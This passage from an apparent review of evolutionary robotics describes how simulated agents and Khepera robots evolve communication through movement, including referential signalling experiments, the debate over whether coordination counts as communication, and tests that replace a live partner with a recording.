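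A call that evolved only to sustain the caller's own escape would not be a signal in the strict biological sense. Nunley's self-regulatory calls seem both to sustain the caller's escape and to warn its partners, and researchers can't tell from the finished agents which function came first. They could find out by examining saved generations, or by evolving new populations in which agents hear themselves but not each other. Any calling that selection maintained in those populations would have to benefit the caller directly.

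## Agents that communicate by movement, without a signalling channel

Nunley's agents had an output used only for calling, just as Mitri and colleagues' robots had lights. Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, argued that models with built-in channels like these can't explain how communication begins. A signal and its response are useless without each other, so selection can't favour either one first on a channel that only carries signals.

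Biologists usually avoid this problem by supposing that the signal or the response had an earlier use. An animal benefits from noticing that another is about to attack, so it may respond to the first movements of an attack before those movements have evolved into a threat display. A signal may also exploit an existing response. Quinn's example is a water mite whose males court by vibrating their legs, which triggers the response that females use to locate prey.

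Quinn's argument is slightly too strong, because Cangelosi and Parisi's agents evolved informative signals even when no other agent could receive them. A signal on a dedicated channel can therefore have a non-communicative origin, but it can't have had another use before it was used to communicate.

### Two robots that settle who leads

Quinn simulated pairs of Kheperas, small round robots with two wheels. Each had eight infrared sensors with a range of just under 5 cm and no means of signalling except movement. The pair started within range of each other and had ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing contact. A robot couldn't lead by just driving off, because its partner would soon lose track of it. It couldn't copy its partner's heading either, because the sensors can't detect which way a round robot is facing.

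Both robots received the same score, so they had no conflict of interest. Evolution solved the task in 27 of 30 runs, always with one robot leading and the other following. Neither robot was predisposed to lead, so they had to settle their roles as they interacted. In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, this usually happened as follows:

1. Both robots turn anticlockwise on the spot.
2. The first to face its partner drives up close and rocks back and forth, roughly 0.25 to 2 cm away.
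3. The partner finishes turning and reverses away.
4. The first robot drives after it, and they keep this formation.

Quinn removed every part of the network that had no function, leaving four neurons and two sensors. As a robot turns, a sensor on its left normally detects the partner first. If the partner is so close that this sensor stays at or near its maximum for three time steps, the robot reverses. Otherwise it keeps turning until a front sensor detects the partner, and then drives forward. The same network can therefore produce either role, depending on how close the partner is when the robot finishes turning.

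Quinn also traced how this behaviour evolved:

| Generations | What the robots did |
|---|---|
| 20–50 | Drove straight ahead and lost each other |
| 50–100 | Began to avoid collisions, so that two robots meeting head-on could get stuck, each edging forward and backing away |
| 110 | Some reversed when a partner stayed close, and a second type of robot then drove after them |
| 110–370 | The two types specialised, and robots began to circle or turn when they sensed nothing, which made close encounters more likely |
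| About 1,000 generations later | Went through the full interaction described above |

The reversing response evolved before the approach that now triggers it. It was useful from the start because it freed robots that had got stuck, and they got stuck only because they had learned to avoid collisions. This history comes from a single run, so it shows that communication can begin this way but not how often it does.

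### Looking for a message in the log

A log of these robots contains positions, sensor readings and wheel speeds, but no separate record of signals. Speaker consistency doesn't help, because a movement is both the message and the action. The experimenter also can't switch off communication alone, because a robot without its sensors would miss its partner's approach and be unable to avoid a collision. Every movement changes how far the pair has travelled, what the partner senses and what the moving robot itself senses.

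Quinn worked backwards from the response, using network analysis to identify the sensor event that makes a robot reverse and observation to find which of the partner's movements produces that event. To confirm the result, an experimenter could hold the left sensor at its maximum for three steps while the partner is further away. If the robot reversed, closeness alone would be enough, and the rocking would matter only because it keeps the first robot close.

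### Conveying a location that only one agent can sense

Quinn's robots had nothing to communicate about except their own positions and roles. In referential communication, one agent informs another about something that the other can't sense, such as distant food. *Evolving Referential Communication in Embodied Dynamical Agents* (Williams, Beer and Gasser, 2008) describes pairs of agents on a ring that evolved this ability. The sender could sense its distance from a target that the receiver had to reach. Each agent had a five-unit CTRNN and could detect the other only at close range.

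Fox and Bullock (2022), in *Nectar of the Bots*, recount that the first senders either pushed and pulled the receiver to the target or waited beside it. Williams and colleagues then confined the sender to a quarter of the ring and put the target in one of four places outside that quarter. The senders evolved a different movement pattern for each place, but these patterns worked poorly for places in between. With ten possible targets, the agents evolved a code that covered the whole range.

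In 2017, Jorge Campos and Tom Froese simplified the task by using a line instead of a ring and giving both agents the same three-unit network. The signaller had to stay between 0 and 0.3 on the line, and the target lay between 0.5 and 1. Each agent sensed its own position and whether the other was within 0.4. The signaller also sensed its distance from the target, but the receiver's target sensor always read −1. The input from the target sensor determined which role the network played.

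Fox and Bullock repeated the experiment and analysed two of the best networks:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents first separate | Both move forward, and the signaller stops at 0.3 | Both move back, and the signaller stops at 0 |
| What varies with the target | When contact resumes | Total time in contact |
| Correlation with the target's location | −0.996 | −0.989 |
| Trials in which the receiver ends within 0.05 of the target | 99.2% | 98% |

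To find out when the target began to affect the receiver, Fox and Bullock plotted the activity of the receiver's units for six target locations. The activity followed the same path for all six while the agents separated, then branched according to the signaller's position. The contact sensor depends on both agents' positions, but the receiver had behaved identically in every trial until then, so the signaller must have caused the first difference in contact.

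The paths also bent sharply when the signaller reached the edge of its zone or the agents lost contact. An analyst might mistake these bends for the moments when the message arrived. Removing the signaller at any point before the final loss of contact tended to make the receiver perform worse. Fox and Bullock conclude that communication was spread over the whole interaction.

The correlations alone don't prove which feature of the contact the receiver uses, because an earlier start can also mean a longer contact. Tests like Bernard and colleagues' would help separate start time from duration, and so would the direction of the receiver's errors. In Network 2, longer contact goes with a nearer target, so if the receiver relies on duration, removing the signaller early should make the receiver overshoot.

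Campos and Froese (2019), in *From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication*, extended the task to two dimensions. The two agents were again identical in structure, but only one could sense the target. They had to work out their roles through interaction and keep movements that communicated separate from those that served only for travel. They evolved a two-part code in which the duration of the interaction corresponded to the target's distance and the angle of the interaction corresponded to the target's direction, much as in the honeybee's dance.

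### Labels that leave the route open

Fox and Bullock question whether agents that convey a location this way are communicating about a distant place. A receiver that sets off at the right moment and speed will be at the target when the trial ends, even if its network stores no record of the target's location. We could equally describe the signal as an instruction about how to move now.

In the task Yao, Nunley and Izquierdo (2023) designed for *Go by Its Name*, the sender conveys only which of two or three labels the receiver should look for. Neither agent knows where the labelled object is, so the receiver has to explore and adjust its search to what it finds. Agents typically distinguished the labels by the number and length of their contacts, and some of the receiver's hidden units retained information from both the contacts and the surroundings.

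Gaul and Izquierdo analysed a related task in more detail in *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*. On a ring, the sender first passes either a single post or a pair of posts. It then meets the receiver with no posts present. Finally, the receiver searches alone for the same kind of post and has to ignore the other kind. The experimenters move the receiver to a new starting point before this search, which prevents it from using its position as a memory, as some of the size-comparing agents did. Only 16 of 176 populations succeeded.

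The pair of agents chosen for analysis had a network that could be reduced to two units. Each contact moves one of the receiver's units a step closer to a threshold, beyond which the receiver turns round and slows down. If the sender has passed a single post, it keeps its speed and crosses the receiver's path three times, leaving the receiver close to the threshold. If the sender has passed a pair, it nearly stops, and the receiver goes by and ends up further from the threshold. Some of these in-between states are not attractors, but they last because the network changes very slowly there compared with the length of the task.

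When the receiver is close to the threshold, it first reacts to one post or two in the same way, by turning and slowing down. If it has met a pair, it runs into them again on the way back, and this second pass returns the unit to a lower level. The receiver then turns once more, crosses the pair a third time and carries on to the single post. Because the network does not distinguish the posts at first contact and the movement that follows produces the different outcomes, it would be misleading to say that the receiver stores the label and later recognises the right post.

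In its initial state, the network reacts in the same way to another agent as to a single post. Gaul and Izquierdo use this to argue against describing such agents with verbs like "recognise", which can imply a distinction that the agent doesn't make in that state. These verbs still have some use, since the receiver does reach the right kind of post, but its success is poor evidence about how it tells the posts apart.

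### When both agents have something to convey

In Fox and Bullock's main experiment, two agents with the same three-unit network start together at the middle of a line, with one target on each side. Neither agent has a fixed role as sender or receiver. Each senses its distance from a different target, and both have to go to the target that is further from the start. Neither can tell which target that is from this distance alone. The agents also sense how far apart they are, and can affect each other only through that distance.

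This was much harder to evolve than one-way communication. The median best score in 20 runs was close to 0.6, and only some networks reached about 0.9. In individual trials, one successful pair seemed to exchange information for about 120 of the 300 time steps and then choose a side. But when Fox and Bullock plotted the paths from all target combinations together, the choice had begun to affect both agents' movements by about step 50.

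Because the agents start from the same state and their sensors have no noise, small differences in how they move can reveal which of them senses the further target. That agent tends to lead and the other to follow, though removing either one makes the other do worse. Fox and Bullock note how much this resembles the behaviour of Quinn's robots, even though their task was designed to require far more. Each agent continues to affect the other after the roles emerge, so the labels "leader" and "follower" don't fully describe the interaction.

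### Whether coordination is communication

Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011), in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated Quinn's experiment with different sensors and a controller made of if-then rules. The most successful strategy was close to the one Quinn had described, but they doubted that it was communication. They illustrated the difference with two ways of collecting a friend by car. If you drive round the block until the friend sees the car and comes out, you are coordinating, because each of you relies on what the other usually does. If you sound the horn three times and the friend comes out in response, you are communicating.

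To decide between these for the robots, Arranz and colleagues looked for signs of ritualisation, such as movements that became exaggerated over the generations. They added sensor noise, which should favour clearer signals, and up to two bits of memory, and tried 18 combinations with 30 runs each. In some runs with memory, the rocking grew from one step in each direction to two, but there was no general trend, and these runs were not among the highest in average score. They call the behaviour "at best a borderline case" of signalling.

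Exaggeration is a useful sign that a behaviour is a signal, but Maynard Smith and Harper's definition doesn't require it. In Quinn's run, robots became more likely to create close encounters after the reversing response had appeared, which suggests that the approach evolved partly because of its effect on the partner. The evidence is incomplete because a robot also has to approach its partner to follow it. Evolving new populations that cannot reverse when a partner is close would show how much of the approach evolves without that response.

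Even if communication is the transfer of information, it doesn't need a dedicated channel or a discrete message. In the philosopher David Lewis's model, a sender responds to some state of the world, and a receiver that can't observe this state acts on what the sender does. *Communication and Representation* (2020) defends this model as an account of what communication is, including signalling within a single organism. The model also fits Quinn's robots if the state of the world is which robot finished turning first.

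It fits Fox and Bullock's one-way task especially well. The receiver starts with no information about a target that could be anywhere in a range of 0.5, and nearly always ends within 0.05 of it. If it always did so, the mutual information between the target's location $G$ and the receiver's final position $R$ would satisfy

$$I(G;R) \geq \log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 2.3\text{ bits}$$

These bits could only have reached the receiver through contact with the signaller, whether that contact works like a word, a push or a gradual mutual adjustment.

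The opposing view is that communication is coordinated activity. Di Paolo, in *An investigation into the evolution of communicative behaviors*, argues that information does not exist independently of an observer, so it can't travel between agents. Di Paolo also objects to including evolutionary benefit in the definition, because this confuses describing communication with explaining it. If one animal's call led a group to kill themselves, we would still want to say that they had communicated.

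Di Paolo supports this with simulated agents that evolved a kind of dialogue even though they all had the same access to information about their environment. By coordinating their actions, they did things that none of them could do alone. A theory based on one agent telling another something new would have trouble explaining this gain. Froese and Fuchs (2012) also conclude from an agent model that interaction can sustain patterns of behaviour that neither agent could produce alone. Campos and Froese describe their own agents' exchange as "interactive mindshaping", although one agent knew something the other didn't.

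These views conflict less than they seem to. The dynamical account explains how information can pass between agents that are continually adjusting to each other. It also helps us avoid the mistake of looking for a single moment when a message is sent, as the two-way task shows. But if we define communication as coordination, it is hard to say what the horn adds to driving round the block, and to make that distinction we need to know why the behaviour evolved.

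### A partner that only replays its movements

To test whether an interaction depends on both partners responding, researchers can replace one of them with a recording. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen did this with two-month-old infants in 1985. The infants interacted with their mothers over live video, but became distressed or withdrew when the experimenters played an earlier recording of the mother. Some psychologists attributed this to an innate ability to detect whether another person is responding.

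Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction*, asked whether agents that had not evolved to detect recordings would fail in a similar way. Two agents with identical three-unit networks moved along a line. Each had one sensor that was normally on when the two overlapped and off otherwise. Their score depended on how far from the start they last crossed, so they had to find each other, agree on a direction and travel together. Sensor readings flipped at random 5 percent of the time, and the motors were also noisy.

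The researchers took the best agent from four runs and recorded one partner's movements in a highly successful trial. They then replayed the recording to the other partner, which started from the same position and internal state. Only the noise affecting the live agent was different. Its average score fell from 268, when both agents were live, to 19. Replaying the other recorded trials produced the same failure.

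A live partner moved away slightly at each contact, which kept the two agents at a workable distance. The recorded partner didn't, so each contact brought them closer and made another more likely. Repeated contact drove one of the live agent's motor units to its maximum, where further contact no longer affected it. The agent then fell behind and headed in the opposite direction. In successful trials, contact kept shifting the network's attractor before the network could reach it, so the travelling pattern existed only while both agents responded.

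Replacing a live partner with a recording separates one-way influence from mutual adjustment, but either can occur with or without communication in the strict biological sense. The agent did not need to recognise the recording as a recording to fail. Its failure also doesn't show that the live agents were telling each other anything, since two partners may need to keep adjusting to each other just to stay together. Recordings can also work as messages, as when vervets ran into trees on hearing calls from a loudspeaker.

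If the agents have no noise, the live agent has to start from a different state, because otherwise the recording will reproduce the original trial. With Fox and Bullock's one-way agents, the experimenter could move the receiver's starting position a little and replay the signaller's original movements. If the receiver still reached the target, the signaller would not have needed to respond to it. The experimenter could then replay movements from a trial with a different target. If the receiver went to that target, it would be getting the location from the recorded movements alone.
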